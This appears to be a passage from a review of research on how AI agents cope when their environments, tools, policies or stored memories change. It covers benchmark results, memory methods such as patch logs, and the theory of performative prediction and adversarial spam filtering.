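The edits accumulate, so the version with removals also contains the earlier additions and shortcuts. Comparing it with the start mixes the effects of all three. All five models, including Gemini, did worse on it than on the version just before it. By that comparison, the largest loss is GPT-5's 0.32, not Qwen's 0.22. The same problem affects the shortcuts. Three models did better with them than at the start, but only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better than in the version just before.

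The other reason is that ProEvolve generates new tasks for every version. It balances easy, medium and hard tasks, but the customers want different things each time, so we can't separate a change in the success rate into the task-mix and within-task parts described earlier. GPT-5's rise from 0.56 to 0.77 could mean that the new tools were useful, or that the tasks written around them were easier.

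The memory experiment in the same paper suggests that the scores may be noisy. Li and colleagues gave agents either logs of their work in earlier versions or summaries of it. The starting version has no earlier version, so by this description all three conditions (no memory, logs and summaries) should be identical there. Yet Qwen3-235B scored 0.59 without memory and 0.41 with summaries, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.53 without memory and 0.68 with logs. Either the agents received information that the description leaves out, or scores can vary by 0.15 or more between equivalent runs. If scores do vary that much, most of the differences in the table could be noise.

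This also makes the results on memory hard to interpret. Averaged over the four versions, both kinds of memory lowered the scores of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised those of DeepSeek-V3.2. After the removals, summaries raised GPT-5's score from 0.45 to 0.53 but lowered Qwen3-235B's from 0.36 to 0.19. Logs cut GPT-5's tool calls from 20.6 to 7.6, but its score fell slightly, to 0.41. Perhaps the most informative finding is that Claude Opus 4.5, when given summaries, more often told customers that it couldn't do something when it had a suitable tool. Li and colleagues suggest that the summaries had given it outdated beliefs about which tools existed.

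In a sample of failed steps from Claude Opus 4.5, about 20–25% weren't the agent's fault, because they required something that no available tool could do. A smaller trial with airline bookings didn't reproduce the pattern after removals: Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.58 to 0.27, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.35 to 0.49.

ProEvolve could isolate the effect of each kind of change if it applied the changes separately to the starting shop and reused tasks that remain possible in every version. If an agent then failed to exchange an order that it had exchanged before, the change in the tools would be the likely reason.

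### When an assumption stops being true

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, do reuse the same tasks. Their agents work in a computer terminal, on jobs from simple file processing to machine learning. Each task has two versions with the same instruction and verifier, but one version changes something in the environment. For example, an agent might assume it can write to a folder called `/workspace` and find that the folder is now read-only. It can still complete the task, say by restoring write access, but nobody tells it about the change.

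A program called AGNI creates the pairs. GPT-5.5 first solves the original task several times, and a language model lists what the successful attempts took for granted. AGNI then changes the environment so that one of these assumptions is false. It keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised one works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once by adapting. Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times per task, all in the same harness. These are the success rates (%) on 140 pairs from the collection Endless Terminals and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2:

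| Model | Endless Terminals: original | Altered | Share kept | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 77% | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 66% | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 81% | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 83% | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 37% | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 49% | 40.0 | 16.6 |
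| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 37% | 21.1 | 6.9 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks, and the ranking changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points behind both on the altered ones. This is direct evidence that a ranking from a fixed benchmark can become wrong after a change, even when the work and the harness stay the same.

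Most agents noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. According to Singh and colleagues, weaker agents more often repeated what had already failed. A language model judged from the logs whether agents had recognized the change and revised their approach, so the exact percentages are less certain than the success rates.

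When the instruction stated what had changed, without explaining how to deal with it, the models recovered between 59% and 82% of the points they had lost. A shop could likewise add a line about a renamed refund field to its agent's instructions, provided somebody knows about the change and realizes that it matters. More reasoning also helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini went from 41.5% on altered tasks at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at its highest, but Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting and lost 4 points at the highest.

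The average fall of 30.7 points on Endless Terminals overstates the effect of an ordinary software update, because AGNI keeps only changes that break the original solution, while most real updates probably leave most tasks unaffected. If one update in fifty broke an assumption behind a given task, the expected loss per update would be about $30.7/50 \approx 0.6$ points. AGNI's selection of changes may also explain why the falls are so much larger than in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which applied standard disturbances instead of looking for a weak point in each task.

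The selection probably also inflates GPT-5.5's results relative to other models', because the benchmark includes only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 solved at least once. Still, the changes aren't specific to how GPT-5.5 works. The seven models encountered the altered part of the environment in at least 90% of attempts and rarely succeeded by avoiding it.

### What the four designs hold fixed

| | TimeWarp | ProEvolve | AGNI | WebPageBench |
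|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Same | New tasks in each version | Same | Same |
| Right result | Same | Set separately for each task | Same | Same |
| What changes | A site's whole design | Tools and data fields | One assumption about the environment | Usually one control |
| Sequence | Five versions in historical order, plus one | Four versions, each built on the last | Original and altered version | Original and alternatives, in no order |
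| Scores by version | Yes | Yes, on different tasks | Yes | Not reported |

AGNI gives the clearest estimate of how much a single change hurts performance, because it changes one condition and reports results on the same tasks before and after. TimeWarp also repeats its tasks, but each redesign combines many changes. WebPageBench could show which control causes trouble if it reported separate scores for each one. ProEvolve is the only one in which changes build on earlier changes, as they do in a real shop, but it doesn't repeat tasks, so the comparison is less clean.

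None of them tests an agent on the same request after the right answer has changed. In TimeWarp, AGNI and WebPageBench, an agent has to find a new way to reach the same result. When the shop shortens its return window, the old steps still work but lead to the wrong result, and no error message alerts the agent. Li and colleagues plan to include policy changes in ProEvolve.

There is also little evidence on the strongest models. TimeWarp's small open models and ProEvolve's models from 2025 are well behind the best of late 2026. WebPageBench tests gpt-5.6-luna and gemini-3.8-flash but doesn't report their results by version. GPT-5.5 is therefore the most capable model with results from before and after a change, and it lost 22.5 points on Endless Terminals and 9.1 on Terminal-Bench 2. So it's unclear whether the problem shrinks as models improve. The models with the lowest original scores on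 Endless Terminals did lose the most there, but GPT-5.4-mini shows that a high score on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee a similar score after a change.

### Training agents for change

Training can make an agent more fragile. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, a small text model, to imitate successful attempts at TimeWarp tasks, then tested it on other goals in every version. Success rates (%) depended on which versions it had practised on:

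| Training data | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1–5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Compared with no training, training on version 1 alone raised the agent's success rate by 1 point on version 1 and lowered it by 9 points on version 5. After this training, its success rate fell steadily from 23.0% on version 1 to 9.7% on version 5 as the designs became less like the one it was trained on. Training on versions 1 to 5 raised its success rate on every version, including version 6, which it had not been trained on.

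Ishmam and Marino offer a simple mathematical account of this pattern. Let $\mathcal{L}_v(\theta)$ be the average error of agent $\theta$ in imitating the teacher on version $v$, and let $\mathrm{disc}(u,v)$ be the largest difference between the errors on versions $u$ and $v$ that any agent under consideration could have. For an unseen version $u$, it follows directly that

$$\mathcal{L}_u(\theta) \le \min_{v}\,\bigl\{\mathcal{L}_v(\theta) + \mathrm{disc}(u,v)\bigr\},$$

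where $v$ runs over the training versions. An agent that imitates well on some version close to the new one must therefore also imitate fairly well on the new one. More training versions make it more likely that one of them is close. But nobody can calculate the discrepancy before the new version exists, and the inequality applies to a given agent, whereas training on another version produces a different agent. It can't guarantee that more variety helps. For Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a variant trained to reason at length, it didn't: after training on five versions it scored 27.9% on version 6, slightly below the 29.5% it had scored with no training.

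The success on version 6 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Version 6 is a minimal design and the one on which the untrained Qwen-3 4B did best, so it's a poor stand-in for a future redesign. Five versions also supply about five times as many demonstrations as one, and Ishmam and Marino found that performance rose with the number of demonstrations. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from variety rather than more data.

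Demonstrations for several versions would normally be expensive, since a recorded series of clicks is useless once the buttons move. Ishmam and Marino's method, TimeTraj, reuses plans instead:

1. A language model drafts a plan for a goal, given the right answer.
2. A person who has used only one version of the site corrects the plan and adds checkpoints, without referring to any particular layout.
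3. GPT-5 follows the plan in all six versions and records each step, including its reasoning and notes.
4. The evaluator discards failed attempts, and the small model learns to imitate the rest.

GPT-5 succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks this way. In a small trial without the human corrections, it succeeded on 60–70%. In a test with 20 goals, correcting a plan took a person 27 seconds per goal on average, compared with almost two minutes for recording demonstrations by hand. When a site changes again, GPT-5 can follow the old plans on the new pages with no further human work, provided the main steps are still possible. They are in all of TimeWarp's versions, but a plan for returning a kettle online would be useless if the shop began to accept returns only by post.

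After training on demonstrations from all six versions, Qwen-3 4B's overall score rose from 20.4% to 37.7%. Imitating GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes mattered a lot, because the model scored only 18.5% when trained on GPT-5's actions alone. The model was tested on designs it had practised on, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

Singh and colleagues deal with the question of variety more directly, because they kept the amount of training data constant. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, on three sets of 8,000 terminal tasks. Success rates (%) on new pairs from Endless Terminals were:

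| Training tasks | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2 | 27.6 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8 | 29.5 |

Ordinary training improved the model mainly on the original tasks. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones more than doubled its success rate on altered tasks and barely lowered it on the original ones. When Singh and colleagues also trained the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, it reached 64.3% on the original tasks and 37.9% on the altered ones.

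This is good evidence that variety itself helps, at least with the kind of changes AGNI produces, since AGNI also made the changes in the test. On TB-Lite, a different set of terminal tasks, success after a change rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%, even though AGNI made those changes too. Developers also can't train on next year's changes, and training on each version as it arrives can make a model worse at versions it trained on before. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, the models' success on version 6 fell, possibly because the later training had overwritten earlier learning.

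## Does an agent's memory help or hurt after a change?

Stored experience helps agents a lot on average. In a 2026 test of 20 models, it still seemed to help on the first task after a change, though much less than before. Agents keep most of the notes that are still right, but their main weakness is that they often need several tasks to replace the ones that have become wrong.

### What agents store

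A deployed language model doesn't normally learn from the tasks it does, so the harness has to store an agent's experience as text and put it back into the prompt later. A *raw history* is a complete record of past conversations and tool calls, but it is long, and the agent has to find the relevant part. A *summary* keeps only a conclusion, such as "the tracking tool rejects order numbers with hyphens". A *skill* is a set of instructions for a type of task, such as how to process an exchange.

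Most memory systems keep only the latest version of a summary or skill, which causes problems when an old rule still applies to some cases. Suppose the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 for orders placed from 1 June, and the agent replaces "30 days" with "14 days" in its notes. On 10 June, a customer asks to return a kettle bought on 20 May. The old terms still cover the kettle, but the agent refuses because its notes no longer include the old rule or when it applies. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this *state collapse* in *EvoArena*. Memory can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping outdated information. In ProEvolve, outdated summaries led Claude Opus 4.5 to tell customers that it couldn't do things it had the tools for.

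### Chains of versions

EvoArena tests agents on sequences of related tasks, called chains, in three domains:

- **Terminal work.** Xu and colleagues turned each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench into a chain of four or five versions, 441 in total. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page on port 8080, but the versions change the deployment method, the folder, the permissions and the rules for code branches. Each version inherits the earlier changes.
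- **Software.** The agent works through real changes to open-source projects in the order in which developers made them. There are 50 chains of 5 to 15 steps, built from 145 different changes. After each step, the developers' own code replaces whatever the agent wrote.
- **Preferences.** Ten simulated users reveal their tastes indirectly in long conversations with an assistant. A user might enjoy hard hikes, avoid them after an injury and later take up easy trails. The agent then answers 505 multiple-choice questions about what the users would want.

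*Step accuracy* is the share of single tasks or questions that an agent gets right. *Chain accuracy* is stricter. For terminal work and preferences, it is the share of chains in which the agent gets everything right. For software, it is the share of a chain's steps that the agent solves before its first failure. The table shows averages over eight models, in percent, with and without EvoMem, a memory method that Xu and colleagues propose:

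| | Steps | Steps with EvoMem | Chains | Chains with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal work | 43.6 | 46.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Software | 27.9 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Preferences | 47.3 | 49.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |

### What a low chain score shows

Requiring an agent to succeed several times in a row lowers its score even if nothing changes, so the low chain scores don't necessarily show, as Xu and colleagues suggest, that agents have trouble keeping track of changing conditions. GPT-5.5 solves 62.8% of the terminal steps. If its results on the five versions of a task were independent, it would complete about 10% of the chains ($0.628^5$). It actually completes 31.8%, about three times as many.

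Some tasks are simply easier than others, which is enough to explain this. Suppose GPT-5.5 has a 95% chance of success on 40% of the tasks and a 41% chance on the rest, and that these chances are the same for every version. It would then solve about 63% of the steps, and its chain accuracy would be

$$0.4 \times 0.95^5 + 0.6 \times 0.41^5 \approx 32\%.$$

These are almost exactly GPT-5.5's real scores, even though the changes do no harm in this model. The real changes may still do harm, but we can't tell from the chain score.

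The terminal agent in the basic condition also has no memory between tasks. It gets a complete, current instruction for each version and has never seen the previous one, so habits from earlier versions can't mislead it. For this agent, a chain is a group of similar tasks, and chain accuracy mostly measures consistency. Gemini-3.1-Pro solves fewer steps than GPT-5.5 (53.8%) but completes more chains (39.3%), because its successes are concentrated in fewer tasks.

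The other two domains have similar problems. On software, GPT-5.5's step accuracy is 49.7%. If the steps were independent, its chain accuracy would be about 11%, close to the actual 12.2%. The code is also reset after every step, so an agent never has to work with its own earlier mistakes, as it would in a real project. The paper's appendix describes a different version of the software set, with 48 chains of two to four steps, so the software figures need extra caution. The preference set has 505 questions in 313 chains, so at least 121 chains have only one question, and chain accuracy is bound to be close to step accuracy.

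Xu and colleagues average their results over all versions of a task. Accuracy at each position in the sequence, starting with the unchanged original, would be better evidence. Even then, a decline from one version to the next would be hard to interpret, because they put simpler changes before more complex ones. A good control would be to run each original task five times and count how many tasks the agent solves every time. If an agent solves 45% of the tasks all five times but completes only 32% of the chains, the changes probably account for the difference.

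### Keeping a record of changes

EvoMem keeps the latest memory and adds a log of *patches*. Whenever the agent revises or overwrites a note, EvoMem saves a patch with the old text, the new text, the time, the reason and the evidence. Purely new information doesn't need a patch. For each new task, EvoMem retrieves relevant notes from the current memory and any relevant patches. In the shop, a patch would record that "30 days" became "14 days" and that the new terms cover orders from 1 June, so the agent could work out that the kettle can still be returned.

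On terminal work, all eight models solved more steps with EvoMem, by 1.1 to 3.5 points. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but it's unlikely that all eight were. However, the comparison doesn't show that the patches were responsible, because the agent without EvoMem had no memory. Any notes about an earlier version of the same task might have helped. On software work, five models improved, two got worse and one stayed the same, and this comparison has the same limitation.

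The preference questions test the patches more fairly, because on these questions Xu and colleagues ran an existing memory system, A-Mem, with and without them. Seven of eight models improved with the patches, but the average gain was only 1.7 points, and GLM-5.1 lost 2.9. GPT-5.5 gained 3.8 points overall but lost 4.3 on questions about how a preference develops over time, where a record of changes should help most. Xu and colleagues suggest that old patches can make it harder to identify the current preference. In another breakdown, apparently for GPT-5.4-mini, scores on the same type of question rose by 5.2 points. Each type has only about 130 questions, so both results may be due to chance.

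EvoMem raised chain accuracy more than step accuracy. With it, GPT-5.5 completed 45.5% of terminal chains, up from 31.8%. That is about 12 more chains, although it solved only about 10 more steps. Completing another chain takes at least one more successful step, so GPT-5.5 must also have failed some steps in other chains that it had solved without EvoMem. EvoMem apparently made GPT-5.5's results more consistent across versions of a task. That is useful to a business that needs a job done reliably every week, but it isn't the same as coping better with change.

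Memory can also make an agent more cautious. Xu and colleagues counted how often three models broke existing features while working on the software chains. EvoMem reduced the average rate from 9.1% to 6.3%. For two models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, it also lowered the share of steps solved, by 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points. Reminders of earlier work may have led these models to protect existing features and meet fewer new requirements, although differences this small could also be chance.

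### The same tasks with and without experience

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of memory more directly. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 18 simulated applications, including a cinema booking system, a hospital appointment system and a cloud data warehouse. An agent works through 16 to 32 tasks in each application, 352 in total, and has to find out how the application is organized and which rules apply. Each application changes between tasks, without notice, one to three times over the whole sequence. Eleven of the 26 changes alter a rule, while TimeWarp, AGNI and WebPageBench include no rule changes.

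Each model goes through every application twice. In one run, it keeps its notes, skills and a searchable history between tasks. In the other, the harness deletes them after every task. Programs score the results from 0 to 100. The following are average scores for six of the 20 models:

| Model | All tasks, without experience | All tasks, with experience | First task after a change, with experience |
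|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Experience raised every model's average score. The benefit was so large partly because many lookups and actions in the benchmark use up a limited budget, which Huang and colleagues set too low for agents to rediscover everything for each task. Memory would help less in a shop where checking the current policy used almost none of the budget.

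The results also show that stronger models still do worse when something changes, which the tests of changing websites and tools had left uncertain. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, among the strongest models of late 2026, scored 28 to 35 points below their averages on the first task after a change. The older GPT-5.5 scored 36 points below its average. The newest models score higher overall, but their scores drop almost as much after a change.

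Still, all 20 models scored higher on the first task after a change than they averaged without experience. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a change usually removes part of the benefit of memory without making memory harmful overall. This is plausible because much of what the agent knows remains true after each change.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two runs task by task. When a change affected where things were stored, how they were identified or which tools to use, the experienced agents' lead shrank by about 36 points on the first affected task. By the fourth affected task, the lead had almost fully recovered after changes to storage and identifiers, but was still 9 points smaller after changes to tools. Only two of the 26 changes involved tools, and each model did one run per condition, so the evidence for this difference in recovery is tentative.

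### Outdated notes survive longer than they should

An agent's score may fall after a change because the agent kept the old rule, deleted too much, or recorded the new rule correctly but didn't use it. The score alone doesn't show which happened, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the agent's saved notes and skills after every task against a hidden list of what was currently true. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with about 99% of Astra's judgments, but two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

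To distinguish failure to revise from failure to learn in the first place, the researchers looked at 487 cases in which an agent had correctly recorded everything that was about to change and at least one related fact that would stay the same. The agents were much better at preserving correct notes than at updating outdated ones. On average, the notes contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Throughout, they retained about 90% of the related information that was still correct.

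Some of the delay is unavoidable, because agents can't record a change before they come across it. In the file-system application, Huang and colleagues tracked when each agent first saw a replacement for one of its old facts. In 104 of 118 cases, the agent had the new fact in its notes by the end of that task. Three tasks after the change, however, 26 of the 118 facts were missing or wrong, including 14 that the agent had previously recorded correctly. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, recorded new folder identifiers but left them out of its notes two tasks later. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B put the new identifiers in its notes but left the old ones in a skill, so its memory contained contradictory information.

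An agent that stores the same rule in several places has to update it in each one. In the shop example, correcting "30 days" in a note isn't enough if the skill for processing returns also contains the number.

### Learning a rule and then its opposite

EvoPathBench, presented by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, separates the effects of new experience by controlling what an agent sees and in what order. Its agents trade in simulated markets based on public data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The model stays the same, and only its stored notes or skills change. Each agent has five learning sessions, which follow one of three patterns:

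- **Accumulation.** All five sessions involve the same type of market, such as one in which prices keep moving in the same direction.
- **Interference.** Two sessions with one type of market precede three with other types.
- **Reversal.** Three sessions follow one relation, and the last two follow the opposite one.

After every session, Lin and colleagues freeze a copy of the memory and test it on new cases, so the test itself can't teach the agent anything. They compare ten methods, including an agent that stores nothing. The table gives results for five of the others, in points of the trading score relative to that agent:

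| What the agent stores | New cases, similar conditions | New cases, altered conditions | Revision after two reversed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent raw history | 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rules based on one session | −0.46 | −0.17 | 0.72 |
| Rules confirmed by two sessions | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| A skill document (SkillOpt) | 0.76 | −0.27 | 0.41 |
| A skill document (SkillBoost) | 1.60 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

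SkillOpt's lessons helped the agent in familiar conditions but hurt it when Lin and colleagues changed how the market data appeared or which opponents it faced. SkillBoost did best in both cases, but it comes from the same research group as the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

After unrelated learning, most methods lost no more of their earlier skill than the agent that stored nothing. That agent did worse on the second test in 24% of cases, which can only be chance because it had no memory to change. SkillOpt, the exception, got worse slightly less often (21%), but it lost an average of 12.7 points in its worst tenth of cases, compared with 7.5 for the agent without memory. A shop that looked only at how often its agent got worse could easily miss this risk.

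The reversal pattern is the closest to a changed return policy. No method passed this test convincingly, because none of the revision effects is statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many methods. The order of the methods is still plausible. An agent that changes its rules after a single session can respond faster than one that waits for confirmation, but it will also pick up more false rules, as its poor results in unchanged conditions suggest. The revision score also measures improvement since the reversal, so a method whose old rule did more damage can improve more by dropping it.

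Safeguards against bad updates can also block necessary ones. SkillOpt and SkillBoost accept a new skill document only if it does better on cases drawn from earlier experience. If the shop tested a new returns skill on last month's requests, the 30-day rule would always score higher. In a separate experiment by Lin and colleagues, adding such safeguards to a simple updater halved the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the updater then missed an improvement in 16.5% of cases. Its checks predicted performance on new cases about as poorly as before, so it was safer mainly because it accepted fewer changes.

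Storing more doesn't reliably help either. Lin and colleagues measure each method's average gain per extra token. The agent that stored raw histories used 142 million tokens, four times as many as the agent that stored nothing, and did slightly worse overall. SkillBoost had the largest gain, 0.80 points with 121 million tokens, but SkillOpt gained more per extra token, with 0.55 points from 70 million.

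### When should an agent check its notes?

An agent could avoid outdated notes by checking everything before each task, but then it would gain little from having a memory. Checking is worthwhile if the expected loss from an outdated note exceeds the cost of looking. If $q$ is the probability that the note is out of date, $L$ the loss from acting on it when it is, and $c$ the cost of a check, the agent should check when

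$$qL > c.$$

ReScopeBench has a clear example of too much checking. In a clinical records system, agents had to make four corrections with a budget of 17 units. Each correction used two units and each lookup five, so an agent could make only one lookup and still finish. The agents' notes already contained all the information they needed, and it was still correct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on the notes and made all four corrections for eight units. GPT-5.4 had noted an earlier problem with one of the records. It made three lookups and had only enough units left for one correction. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro had a similar warning in its notes but looked up only the doubtful record and completed all four corrections.

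In the file-system application, relying on a wrong note did little harm. GPT-5.5 tried to save a file under an outdated folder identifier and got an error. It recorded a warning, looked up the new identifier two tasks later and changed only that part of its note. The corrected note then worked for five more deliveries without another lookup.

The error message made this recovery possible. An agent can also rely on its memory of a tool's field names, because using an outdated name causes an error. A refund under an expired policy causes no error, so $L$ is high and nothing prompts the agent to revise its notes. The shop's agent should therefore look up the current policy before every refund, or at least store each rule with the dates and orders it applies to.

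## What if the world changes in response to the agent?

Responsive drift is change that depends on the agent, as when fraudsters fit their stories to whatever the current agent accepts. A shop shortening its return window is not responsive drift, because the change is the same whichever agent handles the returns.

This complicates the crossed design, because the July shop is no longer the same for every version of the agent. If the shop has used the April agent since spring, July's fraudsters have learned to fool that agent. The January agent may do well against them only because nobody has tried to fool it lately. The tester has to give fraudsters time to react to the January agent to find out how it would do in use.

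### How filters changed spam

Spam is the classic example. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that the first statistical filters worked well, but spammers then began to add innocent words to their messages and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Once filters could detect these tricks, spammers moved on to others. The paper also describes similar contests in fraud detection and in comparison shopping, where merchants kept changing their websites to block programs that collected prices. Web agents could easily meet the same resistance.

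Filters also changed the economics of spam. According to Scientific American's *Spam*, an extract from a history of junk email, so few messages got through that a small profit on a bottle of pills was no longer enough. Spammers had to send many more messages and earn more from each success.

Not every spammer adapts, though. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman checked 169,274 spam emails from a five-year period for known tricks. Some tricks disappeared, while others stayed in use even though filters could detect them.

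### A game between filter and spammer

Dalvi and colleagues treat the contest as a game. Their filter uses *naive Bayes*, a method that gives each word a score for how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail:

$$\text{score of a word} = \ln\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{legitimate})}.$$

The filter adds up the scores and blocks a message if the total is above a threshold. If a message is 5 points over and several innocent words would each lower the total by 2, adding three of them gets the message through. The spammer adds them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the main experiment, each added word costs 1 and a delivered message is worth 20, so the spammer would add at most about 20 words.

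The test data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates how likely it is that the spammer disguised a different message as the one received. This filter missed 93 when the spammer added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

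These results depend heavily on what information each side has. The new filter has exact information about the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer doesn't know that the filter has changed. The filter is also designed on the assumption that the spammer disguises every message worth disguising, so it classifies a message as legitimate if it looks like plain spam that would have been worth disguising. By the filter's formula, a spammer who sent the 481 original messages without disguising them would get nearly all of them through.

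Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter respond to each other repeatedly. The filter's performance kept alternating between two values. The spammer added certain innocent words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer stopped using them. The words then looked innocent again, so the spammer went back to them.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use a more general description that doesn't need an opponent. They write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data that arise once people use that model. One of their examples is a bank that forecasts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They judge a model by its average loss $\ell$ on the data that it brings about:

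$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest $\mathrm{PR}$, with each model's loss measured on the data that model would bring about.

Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. In terms of the bank, suppose it lends to two equally large groups. If forecasts had no effect, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would default. The model forecasts a default rate of $0.5+\theta$ for group A and $0.5-\theta$ for group B, and the forecasts move the actual rates to $0.7+0.2\theta$ and $0.3-0.2\theta$. With squared error as the loss, the results are:

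| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast for group A | Actual default rate in group A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, while the optimal model's are too extreme. But the extreme forecasts push the two groups' default rates closer to 0 and 100%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The optimal model is optimal only for the loss that the designer chose. More people in group A default under it than under the stable model, and a bank that cared about this would need to include it in the loss.

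### When does retraining settle?

Suppose the shop's agent pays damage claims without questions if they are close to what it considers normal. Customers find out and adjust their claims. Let $\theta$ be the agent's estimate of the average claim in dollars, and let the actual average be $10+\varepsilon\theta$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the response: if the estimate rises by a dollar, the average claim rises by $\varepsilon$ dollars. Each month, the shop retrains the agent by setting its estimate to the latest average:

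$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t.$$

Starting from 0, the estimates are:

| Response | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Tends to 20 |
| $\varepsilon = 1.2$ | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Grows without limit |

To see why, look for an estimate that retraining leaves alone. Solving $\theta^* = 10+\varepsilon\theta^*$ gives $\theta^* = 10/(1-\varepsilon)$. Subtracting this equation from the one above gives

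$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^* = \varepsilon\,(\theta_t-\theta^*),$$

so each round multiplies the distance from the stable estimate by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the distance halves every month. With $\varepsilon=1.2$, the formula puts the stable estimate at −50, a meaningless value for a claim, and retraining moves away from it. With $\varepsilon$ exactly 1, no stable estimate exists and the estimate rises by 10 every month. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) has a similar example in which the stable point disappears at the limit.

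Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move when the model moves by one unit, $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining moves the model at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far as the round before. For squared error in the claims example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the limit on $\varepsilon$ is 1. Without these conditions, retraining may still converge, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that there is no guarantee.

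A stable model can also be a bad one. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the shop's estimate settles at $20 and is then perfectly accurate, but the shop pays twice as much per claim as it would if nobody reacted. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for some types of loss, every stable model is close to every optimal one when the response is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest possible loss. In these cases, $\varepsilon$ only has to exceed half of $\gamma/\beta$, so retraining can reliably converge to the worst model.

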